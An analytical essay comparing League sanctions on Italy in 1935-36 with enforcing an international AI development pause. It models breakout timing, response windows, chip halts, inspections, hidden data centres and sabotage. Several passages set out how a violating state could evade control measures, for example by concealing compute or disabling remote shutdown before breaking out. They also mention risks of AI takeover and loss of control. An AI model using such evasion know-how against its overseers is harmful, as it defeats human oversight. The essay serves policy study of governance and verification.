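Italy used most of its oil at home and at sea. The experts estimated that the war zone consumed 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a month, about 7 to 10 per cent of the total. If the government had reserved its entire stock of 700,000 to 800,000 tonnes for the army in Africa, the oil would have lasted between 23 months (700,000 tonnes at 30,000 a month) and 40 months (800,000 tonnes at 20,000 a month), far longer than the seven months the war took.

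The government could have kept the army supplied without shutting down the rest of the country. Setting aside 210,000 tonnes, less than a third of the stock, would have fuelled seven months of fighting at the higher rate. Factories, buses, fishing boats and merchant ships would have run short of fuel much sooner than the army. An embargo could therefore have become fully effective in the experts' sense, with Italy unable to meet most of its needs, while the lorries and aircraft in Ethiopia kept moving.

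The army may have been less secure than these totals suggest, because lorries and aircraft need petrol and most of Italy's imports were fuel oil for ships, boilers and industry. If petrol made up 15 per cent of the stock, Italy had between 105,000 and 120,000 tonnes of it. The army would have used this up in three and a half to six months, even if civilians had received none. Counting from the end of 1935, the petrol would have run out between mid-April and the end of June, which is much closer to the end of the war but still after the Emperor's defeat on 31 March.

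The oil also had to reach Africa, and the ships that carried it burned fuel too. The navy would have wanted to keep a large reserve in case Britain entered the war. A government with three months' oil left might therefore have begun to restrict its army long before the oil ran out. Closing the Suez Canal to Italian ships would have worked without waiting for oil stocks to fall, because it would have cut the army off from its supplies in Italy. The British Admiralty thought that closing the canal would by itself force Italy to submit.

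### Ristuccia's estimates for coal and oil

The economic historian Cristiano Ristuccia examined what would have happened if the League had banned coal and crude oil from 18 November 1935 until early July 1936. He assumed that every country except Germany and the United States would join the embargo, that Germany would send only as much coal as it really did, and that the United States would keep its oil exports to peacetime levels. These assumptions favour the League, because both countries could have sold more.

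Ristuccia compared the coal Italy would have needed from November to June with what it could still obtain. The figures are in millions of tonnes.

| Coal, November 1935 to June 1936 | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Railway stocks | 2.9 |
| Italian mines | 1.0 |
| Imports from Germany | 4.7 |
| Total supply | 8.6 |
| Industrial demand, including transport | 6.4 |
| Other demand, mainly heating | 4.7 |
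| Total demand | 11.0 |
| Shortage | 2.4 |

A shortage of 2.4 million tonnes, or 22 per cent, would have caused an economic collapse if it had affected everyone equally. But the government could have given industry all it needed and made households use less. Cutting other uses by a third would have reduced the shortage to 0.9 million tonnes. Small cuts in textiles, construction and building materials would have saved another 0.3 million. Alternatively, Germany could have supplied the missing 0.9 million for at most 90 million lire in extra gold, about what the reserve was losing each week in late 1935.

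What happened in 1936 supports this conclusion. Even without a coal embargo, Italy cut its coal imports from 13.5 million tonnes in 1935 to 8.7 million in 1936, while industrial production stayed fairly steady. Ristuccia left out companies' own stocks, so the real shortage would probably have been smaller than estimated. An embargo might have caused serious shortages late in 1936, about six months after the conquest of Ethiopia.

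For oil, Ristuccia instead used monthly data from 1930 to 1935 to estimate how Italy's demand for imported crude depended on industrial output, equipment, wages and prices, and then calculated how much Italian industry would have demanded during the sanctions. Assuming Italy had two months of stocks, and allowing for the oil already on its way, the shortage would have started to affect production in March 1936.

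The answer depended on which figure was used for "peacetime" American exports. Ristuccia first used the highest monthly figure since 1929, about 11,400 tonnes of crude. This would have met 72 per cent of Italian demand from March to June, so industrial production would have fallen by 28 per cent. But if the government had doubled the price of oil relative to wages from November, demand would have fallen enough for the American supply to keep production almost normal. With the average peacetime figure of about 2,000 tonnes a month, however, production would have fallen by 80 per cent in March.

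So the same promise from Washington could have made the embargo either almost harmless or devastating to Italian industry. The working paper concluded that the League would have failed acting alone, and that an embargo would not have affected the fighting because the army already had the fuel and equipment it needed to win.

The estimates for oil are much less reliable than those for coal. The equation predicts demand of about 32,000 tonnes in May and none in June, which is implausible for a working economy. More importantly, it covers only crude oil, whereas Italy had few refineries and imported most of its oil already refined. Its recorded crude imports in 1935 were 220,000 tonnes, about 6 per cent of the 3.8 million tonnes of oil products that the League's experts thought it had bought.

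Ristuccia's published article, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), includes more of these products and reaches a different conclusion about oil. Its abstract says that Italy was vulnerable to an oil embargo that included fuel oil and residual oils, the heavy products left after refining. It says the League could have succeeded with limited American help, as long as the United States held its exports of each product to their peacetime level. The article still finds that Italy could have survived a coal embargo with German help.

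The change makes sense given what Italy bought. More than two-thirds of its oil imports between 1932 and 1934 were fuel oil, and the United States supplied less than a tenth of it. Limiting American sales to their old level would still have left Italy with a useful amount of crude, but very little fuel oil. The article therefore agrees with the League's experts, who reached a similar conclusion in February 1936.

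This strengthens the case that an oil embargo could have crippled the Italian economy, but does much less to show that an embargo would have saved Ethiopia. Even an embargo imposed in November would have reached its full effect only as Badoglio was defeating Ethiopia's northern armies. Saving Ethiopia would then have required Mussolini to stop a nearly victorious campaign because of hardship at home.

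### Mussolini's remark to Hitler

Mussolini reportedly gave a much shorter estimate, telling Hitler in 1938 that he would have had to withdraw from Ethiopia "within a week" if the League had extended its sanctions to oil. Many later writers have treated this as proof that the League missed an easy victory.

The remark comes from the memoirs of Paul Schmidt, Hitler's interpreter, which appeared in English in 1951. Even if Schmidt remembered it correctly, it cannot literally describe Italy's supplies. Italy had enough oil for two and a half to three months, so it would not have run out in a week, and an army of several hundred thousand could hardly have left the Ethiopian highlands that quickly.

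But Mussolini may have meant that he would have had to decide within a week to leave. A government that is certain no more oil will come can work out when its industry will stop, and may prefer to negotiate while it still has something to bargain with. A sanction could therefore change a government's mind long before its stocks run out.

Some evidence from 1935 suggests that the threat of an oil embargo worried Mussolini. His delegate to the League, Pompeo Aloisi, later admitted that Mussolini had been "extremely nervous" about one. At the end of November, Mussolini warned Laval that Italy would consider an embargo an unfriendly act, according to *League of Nations Sanctions*. But he had good reason to exaggerate his alarm, since French and British ministers were more likely to drop the idea if they thought it would lead to war.

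The same fear could have made Mussolini fight faster. He had already pressed De Bono to take Addis Ababa before the summer rains, partly to finish the war before the League could add to its sanctions. An oil embargo with a published starting date might have led him to negotiate, or to give the army all the fuel it wanted and order an earlier offensive. Nobody can know which he would have chosen. The stock figures show only that he had enough fuel to continue.

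For the threat to work quickly, Mussolini also had to believe that the United States would restrict its exports and that Britain and France would risk war. Strang thinks an oil embargo could have worked faster than the boycott of Italian goods, but that American sales would have made it ineffective and it might have provoked an Italian attack. Those sales rose while no embargo was in force, so they do not prove that Washington would have done nothing to support one. Ristuccia believes Britain and France could have persuaded Washington to join, but calls this a personal opinion.

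## How much time a secret AI advance would leave for a response

Italy's goal was to control Ethiopia, and in early 1936 observers could see from a map roughly how far its army still had to go. The equivalent goal for an AI project would be a decisive capability, but people disagree about what that would be and whether one exists. Anyone estimating when a project will finish therefore has to assume an endpoint as well as a rate of progress.

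### What might make an AI capability decisive

New weapons might let their holder defeat or ignore later enforcement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses biological weapons, drone swarms, and the risk that whoever controls superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans) could take over. A large enough lead in AI research might also protect a project from enforcement. If its models did most of the work of designing their successors, it could pull ahead so quickly that later sanctions would hardly matter.

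Even if AI becomes very powerful, a lead in it may not last. If rivals copy each advance within months, or if it takes years to turn an advance into weapons, the leader may lose its advantage before it can use it. The leader must also be willing to use that advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union built its own in 1949. American leaders never tried to stop the Soviet programme by force, so the case is better evidence of their unwillingness to do so than of the limits of the bomb.

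### Timing a violator that trains models

A project that breaks a limit on AI needs researchers, methods and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run models). It may have all of these legally before the violation starts. A breakout is the move, secret or open, from compliance towards the forbidden capability. How long it takes depends mostly on how fast the project can do research with what it already has. The response window is the time in which others can still act before the breakout succeeds.

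Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets its inspection goals by how long a government would need to turn diverted material into a bomb. Separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium could be made into bomb parts in days or weeks, so the agency aims to detect their diversion within a month. Its goal is three months for the same materials in spent reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which a government would first have to enrich further. Meeting these goals doesn't guarantee a timely warning, because a government that already has plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form may need less than a month.

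A timely response also requires more than early detection. A 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time.

The nuclear detection goals can stay the same for decades because the chemistry of plutonium does not change. AI research gets faster as projects acquire more chips and better models to help them, so a detection goal that is adequate one year may allow too much time the next.

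### Gan's model of a follower catching up

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimated the response window for an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI development. In the model, one country (the leader) is six months ahead of the other (the follower) when the pause starts. Gan estimated how long the follower would need to catch up if it secretly continued development while the leader complied.

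The follower advances in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, a. It also picks up methods that the leader has already developed, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a share δ of whatever gap remains. With a gap of G, the follower therefore closes a + δG a month. If the leader stands still, the gap reaches zero after

T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a.

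T* is the catch-up time in months, ln is the natural logarithm and G₀ is the gap when the leader stops. The symbol u is the ratio of the follower's initial progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research.

Suppose the gap is 100 units, and each month the follower's own research closes 3.4 units and diffusion closes 13.3 per cent of what remains. Then u is about 3.9, and the formula gives twelve months for the gap to close.

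| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

If the follower kept its initial pace of 16.7 units a month, it would catch up in six months. It takes twice as long because it slows down as less remains to copy.

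In Gan's full simulation, the follower's own research also speeds up as its chips and models improve. Diffusion then supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. The twelve-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, and chose the other values to fit them.

The leader can answer a breakout by restarting its own development. It keeps its lead only if

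D + ℓ < T_catch,

where D is the time needed to detect the breakout, ℓ is the time needed to carry out the response and T_catch is the catch-up time on the date the breakout starts. The leader is also safe if the pause ends on schedule before the follower catches up. After restarting, it must move at least as fast as the follower's own research to stay ahead.

This is the four-part test, but the last part, waiting for the response to take effect, is almost gone. D and ℓ cover detection, decision and application. A leader that restarts while still ahead does not have to wait for the follower to run short of anything.

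### Why the window shrinks while the gap stays the same

In Gan's model, both countries keep building data centres during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months. They can use it to serve customers and do safety research. Neither country's models improve, so the visible gap between them stays the same.

But a secret project that starts later has many more chips. After two years of pause, each country has sixteen times as much compute as at the start. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so the follower could do its own research four times as fast from the same starting point. The table shows the response window in months, assuming the leader can restart without delay.

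| When the breakout starts | Follower in the main scenario | Follower with the leader's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12.0 | 4.4 |
| After one year | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| After two years | 5.7 | 1.2 |

In the main scenario, the window falls by only about half in two years, even though research capacity quadruples, because extra chips do not speed up diffusion in the model. The second follower is also six months behind, but it relies entirely on its own research, so its window shrinks by almost three-quarters. It can cover in 4.4 months what took the leader six because it now has more compute than the leader had then.

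A fixed detection goal can therefore become too slow during the agreement. A goal of finding a breakout within a year would roughly match the main scenario's window for a breakout on the first day. If the breakout began a year later, inspectors who found it after ten months would meet the goal but still be too late, because the follower would have caught up after 8.6 months.

### How delay shortens the life of an agreement

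Gan also asked how long both countries would choose to keep such an agreement. In the example, each government gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A government that breaks out gets 3.2 if the other does not respond, which is 0.7 more than it gets by complying. If the other detects the breakout in time and restarts, it gets only 1.0, which is 1.5 less. Breaking out therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection within the window reaches about 32 per cent.

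To reach that chance within a window of w months, inspectors must average 0.383 ÷ w findings a month against a country that is cheating, so a shorter window requires more frequent findings. At the start of the pause, they need about one every 31 months. Neither government will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At Gan's assumed prices, that buys at most one finding every 18 months, which is enough only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

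The window falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause. Any delay in restarting uses up some of the catch-up time, so the window reaches that length earlier.

| Delay in carrying out the response | Catch-up time needed | Last date at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| One month | 7.9 months | Month 14.8 |
| Two months | 8.9 months | Month 10.9 |

The catch-up time shrinks by only about a quarter of a month each month, so it was a month longer about four months earlier. Each month of delay therefore shortens the agreement by about four months. The League took 42 days to go from its finding against Italy to the main sanctions, and the same delay here would move the last date to about month 13.

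The dates also depend heavily on the price of monitoring. At half the price, cooperation lasts until month 31.8 of a 36-month pause, and at double the price, cooperation can't begin. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the last date would be month 10.9 even with no delay in responding.

This standard makes cheating financially and strategically unattractive to a government that reasons exactly as the model assumes, but a government that cheats anyway has about a 68 per cent chance of success. To be 90 per cent sure of catching a breakout within the original twelve-month window, inspectors would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as the two governments are willing to buy.

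### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values governments place on survival and strategic control. The dates are therefore much less certain than the decimal places imply. The general result, that the window shrinks, needs only that the follower does some research of its own and that its research capacity keeps growing during the pause. It also holds when the length of the period studied changes. That period runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and doubling its length at full speed from 18 to 36 months moves the last date only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

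In the model, a finding is always true and public, which makes the response easier because the leader never has to persuade anyone or wonder whether it has made a mistake. In 1931, by contrast, the League spent months establishing facts that foreign diplomats had largely understood within days.

The League's sanctions were meant to make Italy stop, whereas in Gan's model the leader responds by resuming its own development and lets the follower continue. If the response succeeds, the leader keeps its position, but the pause is over and both countries are racing again. Only a country with its own frontier AI project could respond this way. An alliance of countries without one would have to stop the violator by other means and allow time for those measures to work.

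The leader may not want to restart. The calculations of the last date assume a moderately dangerous race, but the model's own simulation is much more pessimistic, with an 80 per cent chance that a race ends in a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI. At that risk, the leader would rather stay paused and let the follower pass it. The follower could predict this, so better detection would not deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. With the usual monitoring costs, cooperation then holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

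### Whether being overtaken would be decisive

Gan treats the follower's breakout as successful once it passes the leader's frozen position, though the leader may be able to recover. In one simulation, the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits out the entire 36-month pause. The follower passes the leader after a year and stays ahead for at least two years. The leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower advances mainly by copying, so once ahead it has to rely on its own research, which moves at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace at the same capability.

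So the breakout was decisive only if the follower could use its two years in front to do something that the leader's later recovery could not undo, such as disabling the leader's data centres or building weapons against which there was no defence. If all that mattered was who first built the most advanced AI, the follower would have gained nothing by cheating.

The definition of a decisive lead matters even more when two countries have the same compute and models. Either takes the lead as soon as it breaks out, so if any lead were decisive, no inspection could be fast enough. Gan therefore tried definitions that require a larger lead, measured by the progress a project makes at full speed in a given number of months.

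| Lead that would be decisive | Window at the start | Window after two years | Last date at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 months | 0 months | Never |
| 6 months | 6.0 months | 1.7 months | Never |
| 12 months | 12.0 months | 3.9 months | Month 12.4 |
| 18 months | 18.0 months | 6.5 months | Month 22.8 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Governments might disagree about it while the agreement was in force, and a government that believed a six-month lead was enough would have less reason to comply than its rival expected.

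### How closely the assumptions fit AI in 2026

The six-month lag is close to the one reported in January 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its *Data Insights* found that Chinese models had been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023, and that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter was doubling every nine months. Both doubling times are somewhat longer than Gan's six months, and at those rates the window would shrink more slowly.

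The follower's share of compute points in the opposite direction. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent, roughly a seventh as much, to China. Gan's follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute would do research about 37 per cent as fast at the same capability.

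In Gan's nearest cases, 27 and 42 per cent, the windows at the start of the pause are 9.1 and 7.6 months, and cooperation holds only until month 8.0 and month 2.5 respectively. The comparison is rough because a country's chips belong to many companies and mostly do other work. Still, it suggests the twelve-month window may be too generous for the two countries most likely to make such an agreement.

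### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, set a record of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

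The strongest evidence of a further acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks there examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

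The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less specialised for the tests than others. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

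This table shows how each rate would change the time needed for what used to be a year's progress.

| Pace compared with the earlier rate | Months needed |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 12.0 |
| 1.4, with all developers' models | 8.6 |
| 1.9, METR's main estimate | 6.3 |
| 2.8, top of the confidence interval | 4.3 |

These are not forecasts of a breakout, since a violator might have fewer chips than Anthropic and a decisive capability might be more or less than a year's progress away. But a government that based its 2026 detection goals on the pace of AI progress in 2024 and 2025 could overestimate its response window by several months.

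Outsiders would have had trouble noticing the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could be read as showing one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration is much clearer when the graph includes Anthropic's unreleased models. An inspector who looked only at released products would therefore have underestimated the pace, and a project hiding a breakout would not release its best model.

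Access to internal data does not remove the delay. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Although Anthropic had invited them in and worked with them, they published this on 5 November, 113 days later. That is nearly a third of Gan's longest main-scenario window and most of the 4.4 months available against a follower with the leader's compute.

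The public also has to take part of METR's case on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Inspectors under an international agreement would have a similar problem, since other governments might learn how to attempt a breakout from the evidence that proves one.

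Other measurements are more mixed. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models on three measures of capability but not on a fourth. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a METR update of 20 November that found much weaker performance on tasks requiring judgement. Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work at Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, although two were at the top of the capability index.

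These failures matter for timing because choosing what to research depends partly on judgement. A project whose models write code quickly but choose poor experiments will speed up less than its coding scores suggest. But the measurements may not give much warning if models get better at choosing experiments. The full title of METR's November update, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes the words "are getting harder to measure", referring to the same capabilities.

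### What could slow a breakout

Faster coding has a limited effect if researchers spend much of their time on other work. Thomas Kwa argues that this could limit the overall speed-up from Anthropic's reported productivity gains, though others at METR disagree. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. That limit would rise if AI learned to do the other work too, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

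A secret project might also have to avoid using most of its country's chips, because inspectors or customers would notice if they disappeared. This would help enforcement most at the start of the pause. By Gan's formula for a rival that relies on its own research, a follower six months behind would then need 4.4 months to catch up if it had as much compute as the leader, and 11.3 months if it had a tenth as much. If it started two years into the pause, it would need 1.2 and 3.6 months respectively. The delay from restricting it to a tenth of the chips would therefore fall from about seven months to less than two and a half, because a tenth of a much larger stock is still a lot of compute.

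Physical experiments could cause a longer delay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development or particle physics, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. A software capability, such as breaking into an opponent's networks, could be ready soon after training. A new weapon would need to be tested and manufactured, which would take longer and give others more to see.

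The same work describes a scenario in which the technological progress of the past century happens ten times as fast. The first atomic test would then have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, slightly less time than Italy needed to reach Addis Ababa. Officials would not think ten times as fast, and many government procedures would still follow fixed schedules. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

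## Which measures against an AI project could take effect in time

In Gan's main scenario, other countries have at most a year to respond to a breakout. They could restart a project of their own, but to make the violator stop, they have to take away something it needs, and it may be able to do without it for a long time.

A ban on selling new chips leaves the violator with the chips it has already installed. Closing a data centre stops the chips inside it, though the violator may have others elsewhere. The delays in this table are approximate and start when the enforcers learn of the violation.

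| Measure | Trigger | Who must agree | Delay | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic pressure and trade sanctions | Finding of a violation | Each government that applies them | Months to years | Trade and foreign income |
| Halt to new chips | Finding of a violation, or refusal of monitoring | Governments that host the main suppliers | Days to order, years to take full effect | Growth in compute |
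| Inspection and shutdown | Suspicious activity, or chips that inspectors cannot check | Inspectors, or the agreement's governing council | Hours to weeks | Installed chips at known sites |
| Sabotage or force | Evidence of a dangerous project | The attacking government | Hours to weeks, if prepared | Installed chips that the attacker can find and reach |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest set of procedures, in a draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Members would also have to declare, and open to inspection, any cluster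 with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

### Diplomatic pressure and trade sanctions

Under the draft agreement, governments should normally try trade restrictions, asset limits, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, can find that a member has broken the agreement and call for sanctions. It acts only by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself. Even after a finding, each government would have to apply the sanctions itself, as League members did in 1935.

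Suppose a coalition acted as fast as the League might have acted with an oil embargo. The League imposed its main sanctions 46 days after the invasion of Ethiopia, and its experts thought a universal oil embargo would need another three to three and a half months to become fully effective, for a total of about five months. The table subtracts five months from four of Gan's response windows.

| Breakout | Response window | Left for detection |
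|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12.0 months | 7.0 months |
| After one year | 8.6 months | 3.6 months |
| After two years | 5.7 months | 0.7 months |
| Start of the pause, violator with the leader's compute | 4.4 months | None (0.6 months late) |

After two years, the inspectors would have about three weeks to find the project. In the last case, the coalition would be too late even if it knew about the breakout on the first day.

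Sanctions would probably be less effective against an AI project than the comparison with Italy suggests. Italy had to keep buying oil abroad, while a government with a large stock of chips can run them on domestic electricity and pay its researchers in its own currency. Trade sanctions would hurt the rest of its economy first. They might still persuade the government to stop, but as in Italy's case, that would depend on how much hardship it would accept when close to success.

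### A halt to new chips

A few companies control the supply of AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that three firms make the special memory they need. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors. The governments concerned could stop most deliveries within days, especially if inspectors were already tracking each chip from the factory to its data centre, as Scher and colleagues propose. China would suffer less than other countries because it is building its own supply chain.

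The violator would still have its installed chips, which typically last a few years. Gan estimated that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity at the start of the pause would lengthen its catch-up time only from 12 to 13.3 months. The last two columns of the next table come from solving Gan's equations with no further growth in the follower's compute.

| When the breakout starts | Growth continues | Growth stops on the day of the breakout | Growth stopped when the pause began |
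|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12.0 months | 15.1 months | 15.1 months |
| After one year | 8.6 months | 10.4 months | 15.1 months |
| After two years | 5.7 months | 6.6 months | 15.1 months |

The halt comes too late to help much if governments use it only as a punishment. Two years into the pause, imposing it on the first day of the breakout adds less than a month to the window. If the halt is a standing rule from the beginning, the window stays at about 15 months because the violator never gets the extra chips. Better secrecy would also help, since in Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower picks up the leader's methods lengthens the original window from 12 months to 14.9.

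Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, takes nearly the opposite course. The group's announcement of *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040, in a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026). They limit software improvements but keep adding chips, partly because the group thinks larger models with readable reasoning are easier to control than more efficient models without it.

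Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that this stock of chips would make a breakout much faster. In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an uncontrolled burst of AI progress about five times as fast. A burst that would have lasted a year would then take about two weeks, and less than a day after another hundredfold increase by 2040. Forethought would rather ban new chips and chip factories at first and let software improve slowly, though it accepts that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

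### Inspection and shutdown of declared data centres

Under the draft treaty, a government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then orders a special inspection, the host must let the inspectors in within 24 hours. The whole process could take about six days, whereas the League's commission entered Manchuria 212 days after China's appeal.

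But the council must approve these inspections by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory, much as Japan's vote in October 1931 blocked a deadline for its withdrawal. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries collect their own intelligence and receive everything the inspectors learn. It also lets any member act alone as a last resort.

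Most enforcement at declared sites would not need the council. American and Chinese inspectors would have to give written approval before any training run above 10²² operations, and the treaty's technical body could order a run to pause. If that body decided it could no longer verify what some chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off until the body could verify their use again. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work even as models need less compute, because every chip is in a known building and the operator can cut the power from one point.

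That assumes the operator obeys. A government that has decided to break out could expel the inspectors and leave the power on. The expulsion would reveal the breakout at once, but it would not stop the chips.

Plan A is meant to give each country a quick way to stop the other's chips. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep running. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* likewise describes software that would let either government halt work at any time. No committee would need to vote, and the effect on installed chips could be immediate.

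The technology for monitoring and remote shutdown is not ready. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post whose author helped write the plan, estimates that the monitoring equipment will take one or two years. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that remotely controlled chips secure enough to resist a capable government might need two to five more years of development. A violator with time to prepare might also secretly disable the shutdown mechanism before breaking out.

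### Hidden data centres

None of these measures can be applied to a data centre that inspectors do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure new chips enter monitored sites, and finding existing chips outside them. For each task, they look for an enforcement breaking point, the amount of compute below which a measure no longer works. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

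| Computing power, in H100 chips | Electricity use | What an observer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large water-cooling plant, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Little; everything fits in a 12-metre container |

In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better with informants and sales records. But a government trying to hide a site could disguise its cooling or build it underground. Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s is possible, though one at the upper end would be hard to conceal.

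Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if a dangerous project needs 100,000 H100s today, it would need only 10,000 in a little over two years, and satellite detection starts to fail at about that size. This is why their draft also bans research into more efficient training methods.

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. It estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an explosive rate of progress. Gan's follower also does little research of its own, but it catches up in a year because the frontier has stopped moving and it can copy most of the advances it needs. Whether a small hidden project is an emergency therefore depends on how much it can copy and whether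 catching up would be decisive.

Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and do not say what governments would do next. If the host government will not close a hidden site, other governments have to wait for sanctions to work or use force.

### Sabotage and force

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to deter each other by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seeks dominance through AI, its rivals interfere with the project before it succeeds. They could begin with covert operations that spoil a training run, move to open cyberattacks and finally destroy data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments make this sequence clear beforehand, so that a small act of sabotage does not start a war, and that they build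 data centres away from cities.

One government can decide on such an attack alone, and it can reach installed chips without their owner's cooperation. The draft treaty would make this legal among its members. On "credible evidence" of a project, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the project's hardware, provided the action was proportionate and, outside emergencies, other measures had come first. The attacking member would have to state its target publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards. As under the League's 1921 rule that each state judged a breach for itself, the attacker would not need a vote that another member could veto.

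Scher and colleagues point to precedents in Iran. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed uranium centrifuges around 2010. In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. These attacks show that governments will sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme. But they followed years of intelligence work, and an attacker would need similar preparation to hit an AI project within days of discovering it.

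Plan A includes a more organised version of the threat. If one side cheats, the other destroys the cheater's data centres and expects to lose its own. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi classes this as a form of the sabotage proposal, so Forethought's objections apply to both. The cheater could copy its model out before the bombs fell, and if the other side hesitated for a few days, the cheater might have time to finish.

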